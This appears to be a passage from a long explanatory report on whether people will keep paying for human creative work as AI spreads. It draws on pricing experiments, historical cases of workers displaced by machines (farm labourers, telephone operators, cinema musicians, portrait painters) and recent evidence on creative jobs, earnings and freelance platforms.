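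These percentages measure how much exclusivity adds to a print's price, not how much more people pay for human work. If both prints were worth $10 in a large edition, a single copy would be worth $14.40 from the human and $12.10 from the AI. Imas gave a slightly different account in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who introduced him as director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind. He said the price of the AI print was the same whether there was one copy or 500. In both accounts, being unique adds more to the price of human work than to that of AI work.

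That helps a painter or a potter more than a novelist. In the same interview, Imas said the price of the human-made print dropped a lot when there were 500 copies. A novelist who sold only 500 copies would struggle to make a living.

### What do buyers do when they know?

People generally say they prefer human work. In the survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by a human than for AI work. But they did not have to pay anything, so their answers may overstate what they would actually spend.

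In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set up a small real-money market for computer games, with 1,025 participants across three studies. Some participants designed games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent, with three rounds of changes. They included 180 people working in creative industries, such as game developers and graphic designers. AI made other games alone, writing one set of instructions and never testing the result. Buyers then stated how much they would pay to play each new game for at least a minute instead of the plain game it came from.

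In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for those by amateurs, with professionals' games in between. Buyers also rated the AI's games as more creative. Conlon and Schwardmann found no group of human designers whose best games were valued more highly than the AI's best.

The researchers told only some buyers whether a human or an AI had designed each game. Across the studies, buyers who did not know offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games, and buyers who knew offered 6.0 cents more. The 0.8-cent difference between the groups was too small to distinguish from chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer did not help the human-made games either. Buyers had noticed the labels, since they recalled them correctly for 92.8 percent of games.

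Without labels, buyers could not tell the AI's games from the human ones. They put the chance that a human had designed a game at 59.3 percent for the AI's and 58.2 percent for the human ones. Close readers may do little better with fiction. The novelist Vauhini Vara gave seven people who knew her work well two passages of her own and two by an AI model, and none of them identified more than half correctly.

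The type of product may explain why human prints sold for more in Imas and Mandel's experiment when human games did not. A print is an object that someone can own and hang on a wall, while the games gave a minute or so of play. The use of real money can't be the reason, because Imas says that his bidders paid too. Another possible reason is that the games' human designers had used AI, and the label told buyers so. In older experiments described by Columbia Business School, people valued art labelled as joint work by a human and an AI less than purely human art, though more than art by AI alone. A designer who only gives instructions may therefore earn little of the premium that people pay for handmade things.

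Most paid creative work, such as packaging design, probably resembles the games more than the prints. Conlon and Schwardmann expect their results to apply to many mid-level creative jobs, but they are less sure about books and music.

### Who checks the label?

If buyers can't recognise human work, they will pay extra for it only when they trust the seller or the label. Open Forum's *Of art and artifice* points out that people have long paid more for goods labelled "handmade" or "artisanal". But an AI picture costs so little to make that a seller who passes it off as human-made keeps nearly the whole premium. If many sellers do this, buyers will stop paying the premium, even to honest sellers.

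Some organizations have begun checking whether people made the work they receive, and this costs money. According to ArtsJournal, contests now demand documentation of where an entrant's ideas came from, and insurers want proof of human authorship. Platforms can run automatic checks instead. Varnelis reported in *On Substack and AI* that the newsletter platform Substack would scan posts with Pangram, a tool that detects AI-written text. A scan may catch generated text, but it can't show whether a writer talked through the plot with a chatbot first.

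Certificates would also favour expensive work. A check that costs $50 adds 1 percent to the price of a $5,000 painting but doubles the price of a $50 print. Live performance and in-person teaching avoid most of this problem, because audiences and pupils can see who is performing or teaching.

### Trammell's objection

Philip Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch, sets out the main objection to Imas in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He begins with a simple model in which even a mild taste for human work eventually takes over the economy:

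satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

In this model, a person can get up to 10 units of satisfaction from machine-made goods but at most 1 from human work. Once someone has ten units of machine-made goods, ten more add less than 0.001 units of satisfaction, while a second unit of human work adds about 0.23. If machines keep producing more and the supply of human work stays fixed, people end up spending nearly all their money on human work.

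Trammell thinks this will probably not happen, because the model leaves out new products. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000. They could have predicted that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted, and would spend the rest of their income on singers. A thousand years later, people still spend almost none of their income on singers, because they now buy cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. In the model, each invention raises the 10. AI could keep raising it for a very long time, since it would design new products as well as make them.

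He adds that scarcity doesn't protect a product from new rivals. The Coca-Cola Company can limit the supply of its original drink, but the drink's share of US soda sales fell from over 50 percent in 1940 to under 20 percent today as other drinks appeared.

Imas replies in his essay that Trammell is asking what happens to the labour share in the very long run, while he is asking where spending and jobs go once standard goods are cheap. Trammell answers in the comments that Imas's evidence compares rich and poor people choosing from the same goods. A rich person's budget in medieval England would not have predicted how an American with $40,000 spends it today, because most of what the American buys did not exist then.

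Past spending supports Trammell's view on this point, although people also invent new kinds of human work. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson gives the example of podcasting, which did not exist as a job thirty years ago and depends on listeners' interest in the host. Thompson, who makes podcasts himself, admits that his optimism may be self-interested. Trammell acknowledges that nursing and teaching have remained human work so far, but he thinks this is mainly because machines cannot do them.

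But a tiny share of a large economy can still support a lot of people. Trammell puts arts, entertainment and recreation at 1.1 percent of US GDP, and wages in the sector at less than 0.6 percent. In an economy of about $30 trillion, 0.6 percent is $180 billion, enough to pay three million people $60,000 each. The category is a rough guide to creative work, since it includes casinos and gyms and leaves out most film and publishing. But if the economy grew tenfold and the share fell by half, total wages in the sector would still be five times as high. Trammell's objection is therefore stronger as a prediction about the labour share than as a prediction that artists will have no income.

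### Can a better machine outweigh the human touch?

If Restrepo is right that enough computing power can replace the human touch, the threat to artists' income is greater, because people who prefer a human today may change their minds as machines improve.

Trammell's essay suggests one way demand for human-made work could fall. An evening spent at a concert can't be spent on anything else. As machine-made entertainment improves, people miss more by going to the concert, so some would stay at home even if the ticket were free. Appetite is limited too, so people have to choose between a human chef's dinner and a robot's. But although computers have played better chess than people for decades, Trammell grants that people still spend more on watching humans play.

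Imas does not claim to know which effect will be stronger. He told Patel that economists lack data on how demand for human work responds to income and price, and that nobody has established which jobs are relational. He proposes asking people what they would pay for a service that machines provide entirely, and what they would pay if a human did one part of it, such as explaining a diagnosis. Such surveys would measure how much people value human involvement when the alternative is today's machines, but not how they would choose once much better machines exist. Imas agreed with Patel that nobody can collect data on products that don't exist yet.

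### Many creators or a few stars?

Even generous spending on human work could go to very few people. A nurse can look after only so many patients, so more spending on nursing has to pay for more nurses or higher wages for all of them. But a singer can sell the same recording to everyone. Suppose 100 million people each spend $100 a year on human-made writing, music and pictures. Divided evenly, that would pay 200,000 creators $50,000 each. If the 1,000 most famous creators take 80 percent of it, the rest would pay only 40,000 others that amount.

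Trammell allows for this possibility, writing that wages could keep a noticeable share of the economy because of a few top entertainers, while everyone else's share keeps falling. Thompson's optimism also fits a world of stars, since he expects people to want shared experiences organised around individuals who can reach a huge audience.

*Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025) lists the results of *Augmented Intelligence*, an auction in which most of the art involved AI. The sale raised $728,784, and one work by Refik Anadol accounted for $277,200 of that, or 38 percent. One auction is weak evidence about artists in general, but it suggests that a well-known artist can sell work for a high price even when a machine did much of it.

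Exclusivity may make the concentration worse. In a third experiment, Imas and Madarász told some bidders that the people who might lose the chance to buy a print wanted it at least as much as they did. When the number at risk of exclusion rose from one to three, their average bid rose from $3.67 to $4.35. Bids did not change significantly among those told that the others wanted the print no more than they did. So being unique adds value only when other people want the thing too, and hardly anyone else wants a canvas by an unknown painter.

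Imas replies that people don't need to be Picasso, as long as the buyer feels someone made the product for them. That seems most plausible for work with a personal connection, such as a portrait, a pottery class or music at a wedding. Conlon and Schwardmann's buyers never met the designers, and the two economists say that familiarity with them might have made human work more attractive. If couples still want a band rather than a playlist, the money they spend would have to go to many musicians, because no star can play at every wedding.

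## What happened when earlier machines took over the work?

Machines have taken over whole occupations before, and economists and historians have followed some of the people who lost their work. These cases test the farming reply's claims that displaced workers find other paid work and that people keep up an activity they no longer do for money. The relevant facts in each case are where the workers went, how quickly they found new work, what they earned in it, whether the old activity survived, and who paid for it.

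### Farmers and farm workers

Farming's share of the American workforce fell slowly, from 41 percent in 1900 to 21.5 percent in 1930, 4 percent in 1970 and 1.9 percent in 2000, according to *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005). Between 1900 and 1970 the share shrank by about 3 percent a year. If people work for 40 years, about 2.5 percent of them retire each year, so much of the decline could have come from farmers retiring while their children took other jobs.

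Many people also had good reason to leave farming. In 1930 it employed 21.5 percent of workers but produced only 7.7 percent of GDP, so the average farm worker produced little more than a third as much as the average American worker. Eisner (2021), in *Essays on Labor and Employment in the Macroeconomy*, cites research finding that better jobs elsewhere drew more people out of farming than machines displaced.

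The people whom machines pushed out fared worse. French (2022), in *Essays in Labor Economics*, compared farm workers in counties with smooth land, which suited tractors and other large machinery, with similar workers in counties with rugged land. Where farmers invested one standard deviation more in machinery between 1910 and 1920, hired workers were about 10 percentage points more likely to leave agriculture. They were no more likely to move away, and they tended to take local jobs that paid less than the jobs others found after leaving farming. Farm owners mostly stayed, and output per worker in their counties rose.

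The gap carried over to their children. By 1940, farmers' sons from the more mechanised counties earned more than farmers' sons from elsewhere, while the sons of displaced labourers seem to have earned less than the sons of other labourers who left. The second finding is weaker because the people who left may have differed in ways the census did not record. In French's model of the period, the machinery made 84 percent of people better off over their lifetimes and 16 percent worse off. The losses came to 11 percent of the gains, so the winners could have fully compensated the losers and kept most of their gains. But the federal farm programmes that began in 1933 mainly supported farm prices, which did little for labourers who had already left.

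Eisner's own study of the Midwest is less encouraging about adults' ability to adapt. Early tractors were too low to pass over crops such as corn, so she compared places that grew such crops with places that grew small grains. Among farm workers who were already adults in 1910, those in areas that adopted more tractors were less likely to have a job by 1930 and more likely to have left the labour force. People who were children in those areas in 1910 were more likely to work in agriculture as adults, apparently because they could learn to use the new machines. But by 1940 they had lower wages, though more income from other sources, and were less likely to have attended high school. Eisner concludes that people adjust to new technology between generations rather than within a working life.

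The evidence conflicts on how many people tractors drove off farms. *Have Robots Taken All of Our Jobs Before?* (2019) estimated that for every ten farm residents exposed to tractors in 1910, four had left the farm by 1930 and five by 1940. Manufacturing gained only two jobs for every ten residents exposed, so the others who left would have had to find something else.

The best outcome was in Norway, where milking cows by hand was a common job for young women. Ager, Goñi and Salvanes (2023), in *Gender-Biased Technological Change*, followed about 380,000 women from rural areas. The number of milking machines on farms rose from about 6,000 to 40,000 during the 1950s, and the number of women hired for farm work fell by 80 percent between 1948 and 1961. Women in the most affected areas lost substantial income at first. They then moved to towns, got more education and found better-paid work,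 and their children also did better. In the long run, women from an area with one standard deviation more exposure rose by only one percentile in the income distribution. This gain depended partly on having a college within reach and on the growth of jobs in teaching, childcare and offices.

Without such growth, displaced workers can end up worse off. During the Great Depression, many people who lost work on mechanised American farms turned to subsistence farming because the towns had no jobs for them.

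Many Americans still grow food and keep horses, even though machines took over the work. About a third of American households grow some of their own food. The number of working horses and mules on American farms fell from 21.6 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960, but the country still has more than six million horses, most of them for riding, racing and showing. Many people who count as farmers also farm partly for pleasure. In the older figures in Living History Farm's *Making Money*, farms that sold less than $10,000 of produce a year made up 58 percent of the total, and owners of the smallest farms covered average losses of $5,560 with income from other jobs. Dimitri and colleagues report that 93 percent of farm households had some income from outside the farm by 2002.

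Gardening shows that people can keep doing an activity after it stops paying, provided they have money from somewhere else. It also gives beginners results quickly. A beginner can grow edible tomatoes in one summer, but learning the violin takes years of practice before anyone else would want to listen.

### Telephone operators

Telephone operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, and around 1920 this was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Over the next twenty years AT&T, the dominant telephone company, installed equipment in more than half of the national network that let customers dial calls themselves. It usually converted a smaller city all at once, but it converted similar cities at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial telephones in 1924, while Lowell, ten miles away, got them in 1939. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum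 and Gross (2024) used these differences in timing to measure how the change affected the women.

After a city switched to automatic telephone switching, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. Among women who already had the job, those over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all ten years later than operators in cities that had not switched. The effect on younger operators' employment was smaller and less certain. Those still working were in occupations that paid about 5 percent less than the ones they would otherwise have had.

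A government survey from the time found that a year after losing their jobs, 18 of 78 operators were back at the telephone company and 33 worked elsewhere, in shops, offices, factories and restaurants. The other 27 had not found work or had stopped looking. Many of those with new jobs had spent time unemployed and now earned less.

Young women who came of age after the change did much better, and were just as likely to have a job as young women before it. The lost operator jobs had made up about 1.5 percent of young women's jobs, and growth in restaurant and secretarial work replaced almost all of them. The youngest women more often went into restaurant work, which paid less, while those in their early twenties more often became secretaries on similar pay. Much of the secretarial growth was in industries that had not previously employed such workers, which suggests that employers found new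 work for women who would once have become operators.

Imas told Patel that operators found other work at lower salaries and were mostly underemployed. That fits many of the women who lost their jobs, but it is too pessimistic about those who came after them. Feigenbaum and Gross found no clear fall in young women's wages, although they could not rule out a change of 10 percent in either direction. The recovery was weaker in cities that depended on manufacturing and in places where the Depression had reduced demand.

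In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2021), Feigenbaum and Gross found that AT&T took nearly a century to replace the women who operated its telephone switchboards with switching equipment that dated from the 1880s. The activity disappeared with the job, because people had operated switchboards for pay and hardly anyone has wanted to do it since.

### Cinema musicians

Musicians lost their work much faster. In 1926, about 22,000 of them, a fifth of the national union's members, accompanied silent films in American cinemas, according to Allegro's *Music History* (2010), an article from the New York musicians' union based on work by the historian Robin Kelley. Equipment for sound films cost between $9,000 and $15,000, while a 15-piece orchestra could cost nearly $50,000 a year, so a cinema that dismissed such an orchestra could recover its investment in two to four months.

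*The Birth of the Talkies* reports that only 157 of some 20,000 American cinemas could show sound films at the start of 1928. Within a year more than 1,000 were showing them, and most cinema musicians soon lost their jobs. When the Loew chain dismissed its musicians, Variety (1928) reported that some had found other jobs but most were still out of work. The president of the musicians' union told Time that sound films had left 10,000 musicians jobless. The Auckland Star's *Talkie Victims* (1930) reported that most of the 140,000 professional musicians in the United States and Canada had lost their jobs, but cinemas had never employed that many.

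The same newspaper reported that 400 musicians in New York and Hollywood studios now supplied the music for sound films and singing records across the country. That is one studio job for every 55 cinema jobs that had existed in 1926. The studio musicians presumably did well, but the others could not move into studio work because one recording served every cinema.

Musicians tried to persuade the public that live music was better. Their union taxed members 2 percent of their pay and had raised $1.5 million by the end of 1928. It bought newspaper advertisements, including one that showed a robot tearing at a harp while a dog howled. Some strikes won a short reprieve. In St Louis, musicians got seven weeks' full pay without playing. But weekly cinema attendance rose from 50 million in 1926 to 90 million in 1930, and the union's New York branch gave up its campaign in 1937.

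This is some evidence against the view that people will pay extra for human work. Audiences had heard live music every week and could easily compare it with recorded music, yet they went to the cinema more often after the live music ended. However, they had come for the film, and sound films also let them hear the actors. Concert audiences come for the musicians, so they might have been less willing to accept recordings.

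Amateur music changed but did not die out. American piano production peaked around 1909 and fell steeply in the 1920s, when families could buy a gramophone or a radio instead. Playing at home was no longer the only way to hear a favourite song. Later generations took up the guitar, and many learnt by copying records. Recording also became a source of income, which file sharing reduced after 1999. But the people who lost out were often not the ones who benefited. A theatre violinist who lost his job in 1929, for example, gained little from the record industry of the 1960s.

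### Portrait painters

Photography became public in 1839 and within a few decades had taken most of the trade in miniatures, which were small painted portraits. Some of the painters became photographers or coloured photographs by hand. They could find this work because early cameras needed skilled operators and many more people could afford a photograph than a painting. The American census counted 938 makers of daguerreotypes, an early kind of photograph, in 1850 and more than 3,000 photographers in 1860.

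Of these cases, photography best supports the idea that cheaper creative work can employ more people. But the new jobs depended on cameras being hard to use. People who sat for a portrait in 1850 could not take it themselves, whereas a client today can type a description into an image generator. Someone still has to choose among the results, but that takes less time than drawing, and the client can often do it.

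Painted portraits survived as an expensive product for people and institutions that specifically want a painting, such as universities honouring a former president. Millions of amateurs also paint. The middle of the market disappeared, along with much of the routine work that had let competent but unremarkable painters make a living.

### Chess and Go

Chess is a different kind of case because few people ever bought chess moves for their usefulness. Players earned money from prizes, sponsors, books and lessons, and a stronger machine did not directly replace any of these. Chess is therefore weak evidence about displaced workers, but better evidence about whether people stay interested in an activity after machines surpass them.

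People kept playing chess after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In December 2022 the website Chess.com passed 100 million registered accounts, although some people have several and many accounts are inactive. Lockdowns and a popular television series explain much of the recent growth, but computers also helped by giving beginners an opponent at any hour and letting spectators see immediately who is winning.

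Professional chess players' incomes have not kept pace with the game's popularity. The world championship match had a prize fund of $3 million in 1990 and $2.5 million in 2024, a large fall after inflation. Some leading players now earn more from streaming their games than from prize money, and many lower-ranked professionals live mainly by teaching. A few popular players can entertain the whole audience, even if it has grown enormously.

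Go gives more reason for concern. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, by four games to one. Lee retired in 2019, in part, he said, because even the best human would still be weaker than AI. In 2024 Myongji University in South Korea decided to close its Go department, which had taught the game as a degree subject since the 1990s. AI may have worsened Go's decline, but it did not start it. Go had been losing players in Japan for decades before AlphaGo, and young people in Japan and South Korea have many other games to choose from.

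Professional Go players study the moves that programs recommend, and their play has improved since AlphaGo. But at least one great player lost the wish to compete, a loss that counts of players and prize money would not show.

### What survived, and who pays for it

| Work | Paid jobs that remained | Unpaid activity | Who pays now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | Under 2% of US workers | Very common | Food buyers and taxpayers; hobbyists from other income |
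| Telephone operating | Almost none | None | Nobody |
| Music in cinemas | A few hundred in studios by 1930 | Common, as amateur music | Film companies; amateurs from other income |
| Portrait painting | A small, expensive trade | Common | Wealthy sitters and institutions; amateurs from other income |
| Chess and Go | Few, as before | Very common in chess, declining in Go | Sponsors, fans and pupils; amateurs from other income |

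None of the occupations that machines took over kept most of its paid workers. Farming still employs many people, but only because it was once so large. Photography created many jobs, but they were in operating cameras rather than in painting.

The second claim in the farming reply holds up well. People keep doing activities they enjoy even when a machine does them better, and they drop the ones they did only for money. They clearly enjoy music, drawing and storytelling, but do at least some translation, copywriting and bookkeeping only for money.

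But nearly all the hobbyists paid for their hobby with wages or pensions from other work. The activity can survive the loss of its own income much more easily than the loss of everyone's income. The claim about hobbies therefore depends on the claim about jobs, unless governments or owners of capital support people without wages.

Keeping up a skill is harder than keeping up the activity. A cinema musician got hours of paid practice every day, while an amateur with a full-time job has to practise in the evening.

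### Where would people go this time?

When earlier machines took over work, people moved into jobs that machines could not yet do. Farm labourers went to factories and shops, young women who might have become telephone operators became secretaries and waitresses, and Norwegian milkmaids became teachers and office workers. AI may leave no such jobs to move into, because the secretarial work that employed many young women in the 1930s is now among the easiest for AI to do.

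Telephone operating made up about 2 percent of young women's jobs, so other jobs could absorb the women who would have become operators. But if AI replaces illustrators, translators, programmers and accountants at about the same time, they will all be looking for work together. Better jobs elsewhere also did more than machines to draw people out of farming. Demand for human labour was growing then, and it might not grow the same way with AI.

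The farm horse is the standard example of what could go wrong, because tractors made farms more productive without creating new work for horses. Imas answers that buyers cared only about what the horse produced, whereas people sometimes care that a human was involved. He told Patel that his hopeful scenario works only if this preference is strong enough and covers enough jobs. That condition matters because people still keep horses for enjoyment, but in far smaller numbers than when farms needed them.

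Trammell, in the same conversation, explained why history may be a poor guide: in a sense, nothing has yet been completely automated. A factory may have few workers, but people still build its machines, mine its materials and design its products. When this work is counted across the whole supply chain of American computers and electronics, owners of capital receive only about half of the value. Because automation has so far always left some human work in the chain, more production has meant more demand for people. A product made by machines from beginning to end would be new, but he thinks labour's share of income could rise or fall even then.

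Imas cites a related argument by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson that automation can raise or lower pay, depending on which part of a job it removes. Accounting software took over bookkeepers' simpler tasks, so the remaining work was more specialised, paid better and employed fewer people. Inventory systems took over warehouse workers' harder tasks, so more people could do the job and pay fell. Both results require that some of the job remains, so they offer little guidance about a future that Autor and Thompson also consider, in which human expertise loses all its economic value.

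### Forecasters have been wrong before

The best reply to these worries is that people have had them for two hundred years. David Ricardo at first expected the machines of the Industrial Revolution to benefit everyone, then came to fear that they would cause mass unemployment. Imas told Patel that Ricardo was right about the jobs that would disappear but missed that people would spend the money they saved on other things, which would create new jobs. Imas said that a larger share of Americans of prime working age had a job in 2026 than at any time except the peak around 2000.

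New work may appear even if nobody can name it now. A farmer in 1900 could hardly have predicted physiotherapists or web designers. Such surprises are evidence that people will want new things, but not that they will need other people to make them, because a sufficiently general AI might learn a new job as quickly as a person could train for it. Imas uses the story to show how hard prediction is, and does not claim that full employment will follow again.

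For the next several years, workers displaced by AI seem more likely to find other work, as people did after earlier machines, than to become unneeded, as horses did. AI is much better at writing, drawing and coding than at nursing or repairing a roof, so there are still other jobs to move into, at least if robots improve more slowly than software. But the people who lose their work may not be the ones who benefit. The new secretarial jobs of the 1930s went largely to women who had never been telephone operators, while many older operators stopped working. A professional illustrator in her forties today would be in the same position as those older operators.

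## Have creative workers lost jobs and pay so far?

Many creative workers have lost jobs and pay, but AI is only one of the reasons. The clearest losses to AI are in freelance writing, translation and illustration, where a client can replace a person with a machine on the next order. Film and television have lost far more jobs, but AI probably isn't the main reason.

### Jobs on American payrolls

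Politano (2026), in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, counted more than 200,000 jobs lost in American creative industries over four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year. Only the recessions of 2001 and 2008 brought media job losses as heavy and prolonged, and this time the wider economy was not in recession. Film and television lost more than 100,000 jobs, nearly a third of the industry's total, and written publishing lost more than 70,000.

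Politano thinks the clearest sign of AI's influence is that every branch of the digital arts is losing jobs while in-person entertainment grows at a healthy pace. AI would produce that pattern, since it can generate film clips but not live performances. But so would several other changes he lists: Hollywood companies have merged, studios have moved production abroad, and audiences have turned from television to creators on social media. None of these takes much work away from live entertainment. Theatres and music venues were also recovering from larger losses in the pandemic, so they would probably have grown faster for a while even without AI.

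Some of the decline began long before generative AI, since newspapers and magazines have been cutting jobs for decades. Employment in broadcasting, streaming and graphic design was steady until recently, so the losses there are better evidence for Politano's suspicion. Companies are unlikely to disclose what they have automated because, as he points out, admitting to AI use could anger the public and weaken their copyright in the work.

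Palmedo, Lutes and Safner (2026), three economists at the US Copyright Office, made a similar but more formal comparison in *AI Skill Demand and Employment Stratification in Copyright-Intensive Information Industries*. They compared film and sound recording, publishing, and broadcasting with all other industries. Between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, payroll employment fell by an average of 6.0 percent in the copyright industries and rose by 3.9 percent in the others. The 2023 strikes by Hollywood writers and actors do not seem to explain the difference, because the result barely changed when the economists left out New York and California for the middle of that year.

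The gap of about ten points measures AI's effect only if media jobs would have grown like the rest without AI. The two groups had moved roughly together before 2023, although the formal test of this was borderline (p = 0.089). A bigger problem is that anything else that hurt media companies after 2022, such as the end of the streaming boom, would create the same gap. Palmedo and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Their publishing group also includes software companies, so the figure doesn't describe books and newspapers alone.

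They also found that, after 2022, each additional advertisement in a city for a job requiring AI skills was associated with about three more jobs for people with a bachelor's degree and no clear change for people without one. It was associated with fewer jobs for people aged 22 to 24, but that was already true before ChatGPT. These are only correlations, but they suggest that some workers may have gained from AI even while their industry shrank.

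### Growing occupations in shrinking industries

By contrast, *Creative Disruption* (2026), published in April by Otis College, a Los Angeles art school, concludes that AI is not responsible for California's loss of creative jobs. It puts the loss since late 2022 at about 114,000 jobs, or 14 percent. Film, television and sound lost 29.6 percent. The report's main reason is that the occupations most exposed to AI have grown. On each of three measures of exposure, the most exposed quarter of jobs grew faster than jobs in the rest of the economy. The numbers of writers, artists and software developers rose, while the numbers of actors and dancers, whose work AI can do less of, fell.

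Exposed occupations can grow while creative industries shrink, because a creative industry's job count includes people in other occupations and leaves out creative workers employed elsewhere. When a film studio closes, the jobs lost in film include those of drivers, carpenters and accountants as well as screenwriters. If one of the screenwriters then takes a writing job in a bank's marketing department, the film industry has lost a job but the country has as many writers as before.

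Freelancing widens the difference between the counts by industry and the counts by occupation. The industry counts come from payroll records, which leave out the self-employed. Otis College's occupation counts come from a household survey, in which people report their own work whether or not they have an employer. A magazine writer who loses a salaried job and then lives on occasional articles drops out of the payroll count but is still counted as a writer in the household survey, perhaps on half the income. The number of writers can therefore rise while writing pays less.

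Otis College presents the growing occupations as Californian, but the underlying survey is national, so the growth may have happened outside California. Its figures also end in 2025, while Politano's run into the summer of 2026 and include a recent acceleration in losses. Software developers far outnumber writers and artists, so programming may account for much of the growth in exposed jobs.

Otis College also uses shift-share analysis to split the lost jobs into a national and a Californian part. The national part is the number of jobs the state would have lost if its creative industries had followed the national trend. The Californian part is the remainder, which Otis College attributes to local conditions, such as the high cost of living. Each part came to 57,000 jobs. The Californian losses probably have little to do with AI, since the industries least exposed to it did worst compared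 with the rest of the country. But if AI eliminated creative jobs across the United States, those losses would be in the national part, along with jobs lost to every other nationwide change, so Otis College's evidence does not fully support its claim that AI is not responsible.

In interviews with more than 20 people in visual effects, animation, software and related fields, nobody described AI taking over an entire role, which gives some support to the view that AI has replaced tasks rather than jobs. On one television production, 15 artists were correcting AI output, which cancelled out the savings. But a video editor said the budget no longer covered an assistant editor, and that people recommended AI tools instead. Interviews with people who still work in an industry also reveal little about those who have left it.

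AI was probably not the main cause of the fall in film and television employment, much of which came while AI video was still too crude for a finished film. Streaming services had spent heavily on new programmes to attract subscribers, then cut back when subscriptions did not cover the cost. By late 2025 about 43 percent of film and sound companies used AI, compared with 20 percent of all American companies, but several studios told Otis College that they used it mainly for tasks such as email and billing. But the streaming slump becomes a less convincing explanation each year, because AI video has improved and jobs were still disappearing in 2026.

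Data on job advertisements are more encouraging. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) reported that US advertisements for creative professionals rose between two counts six months apart. However, six months is too short to tell a trend from an ordinary fluctuation, and Adobe sells AI tools to these professionals.

### Have artists' earnings fallen?

Job counts do not show what the remaining workers earn. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) compared artistic occupations with more and less exposure to language models between 2017 and 2024. Exposure scores range widely within the arts, from about 0.70 for music directors and composers to 0.54 for animators and special effects artists, 0.18 for actors and 0.04 for dancers (Makridis, *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*).

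Through 2023, the earnings of artists more exposed to AI did about as well as those of other artists, and slightly better in some versions of the analysis. Employment in the more exposed occupations grew more slowly in 2023 in some versions, while others showed no clear difference.

Artists' hours changed more than their pay. In census data that include freelancers, artists in occupations exposed to AI earned modestly more in 2023, but this gain faded somewhat in 2024. Their working hours rose from 2022 and stayed higher, and working longer for roughly the same money means earning less per hour. Makridis, writing for the Association for Cultural Economics International, suggests that artists may be trying out more versions and spending more time on coordination without earning more for it. ChatGPT cannot fully explain the longer hours, since it was only released at the end of November 2022.

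These results are good evidence that artists' pay did not collapse in the first year of ChatGPT, but weak evidence about 2026, because AI has improved enormously since then. The control group also consists of other artists, so the comparison can miss losses that all artists share. If AI led studios to make fewer films, for example, composers and actors would both earn less, and the gap between them might not change. The scores also measure what language models can do, so they may be too low for illustrators, who compete mainly with image generators.

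Average earnings also leave out people who have given up the work. Suppose five full-time illustrators earn £15,000, £20,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £50,000, so their median (middle) income is £30,000. If the two lowest earners lose commissions and go part-time, the median for full-timers rises to £40,000, although nobody earns more. The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025) reports that median earnings were rising for full-time illustrators in the US and UK but falling for part-timers, and that more illustrators were taking jobs outside the field. A similar shift may explain these results.

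### Freelance platforms

Freelance platforms show changes in demand sooner than payrolls because clients hire for short projects and can stop without dismissing anyone. In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou describe their study of Upwork, one of the largest platforms. They compared freelancers whose work AI could do, such as proofreaders, with those in fields that early AI tools hardly affected, such as video editing. After ChatGPT's release, the first group won about 2 percent fewer contracts a month and earned about 5 percent less. The image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, released earlier in 2022, had an effect of the same size on the services they could replace.

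Earnings fell more than the number of contracts, which implies that the average contract paid about 3 percent less. The losses are small, but the data cover only the first six to eight months after each release, and the losses were still growing at the end of that period.

The most experienced and best-rated freelancers lost more than others in the same occupation. Hui and his co-authors suggest that AI lets beginners produce work that is nearly as good, so clients have less reason to pay extra for a strong reputation. If this continues, spending years getting good at something will add less to a person's income.

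Research that counted clients' job posts rather than freelancers' contracts found larger effects. Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found the 21 percent fall in automation-prone job posts that Hazra and colleagues cite, which appeared within eight months of ChatGPT's release. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (Hasan, 2026) reports that they also found a 17 percent fall in posts for image creation after image generators arrived. Hui and his co-authors may have found much smaller effects because some freelancers leave when work declines, and those who stay can then win a larger share of what is left. The two teams also grouped occupations differently.

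Later research found even larger falls in demand for the most replaceable work. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the evidence up to September 2025, reports that platform demand for skills such as writing and translation fell by 20 to 50 percent, while demand for work on AI itself rose. It also reports that the economic effects of AI on workers in Denmark remained below 1 percent. Both findings are plausible because an employee usually does many tasks under a lasting contract, while a platform client buys one task at a time and can easily stop.

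Falling demand can also push down prices. Hasan interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in mid-2025. Twenty-one used AI in their own work, and sixteen said it was replacing freelance work. One described an unwritten rule in his community against designing a logo for less than $5. He said designers now accept $1 to $3, and he blamed this first on newcomers who undercut everyone else, then on template websites and AI. Another freelancer said clients offered her less because they could do the job with AI, a claim that can lower the price even if it is wrong.

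Hasan calls the freelancers' situation an "adoption bind". They use AI to keep up, but when competitors and clients have the same tools, the price of their work falls. Suppose AI lets a designer make five logos in the time one used to take, while the price per logo drops from $5 to $2. The designer earns twice as much per hour only if orders increase fivefold. With the same number of orders, income falls by 60 percent. Only three of the 30 freelancers described price pressure directly, so the interviews show how prices can fall but not how often they do.

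### What creators report

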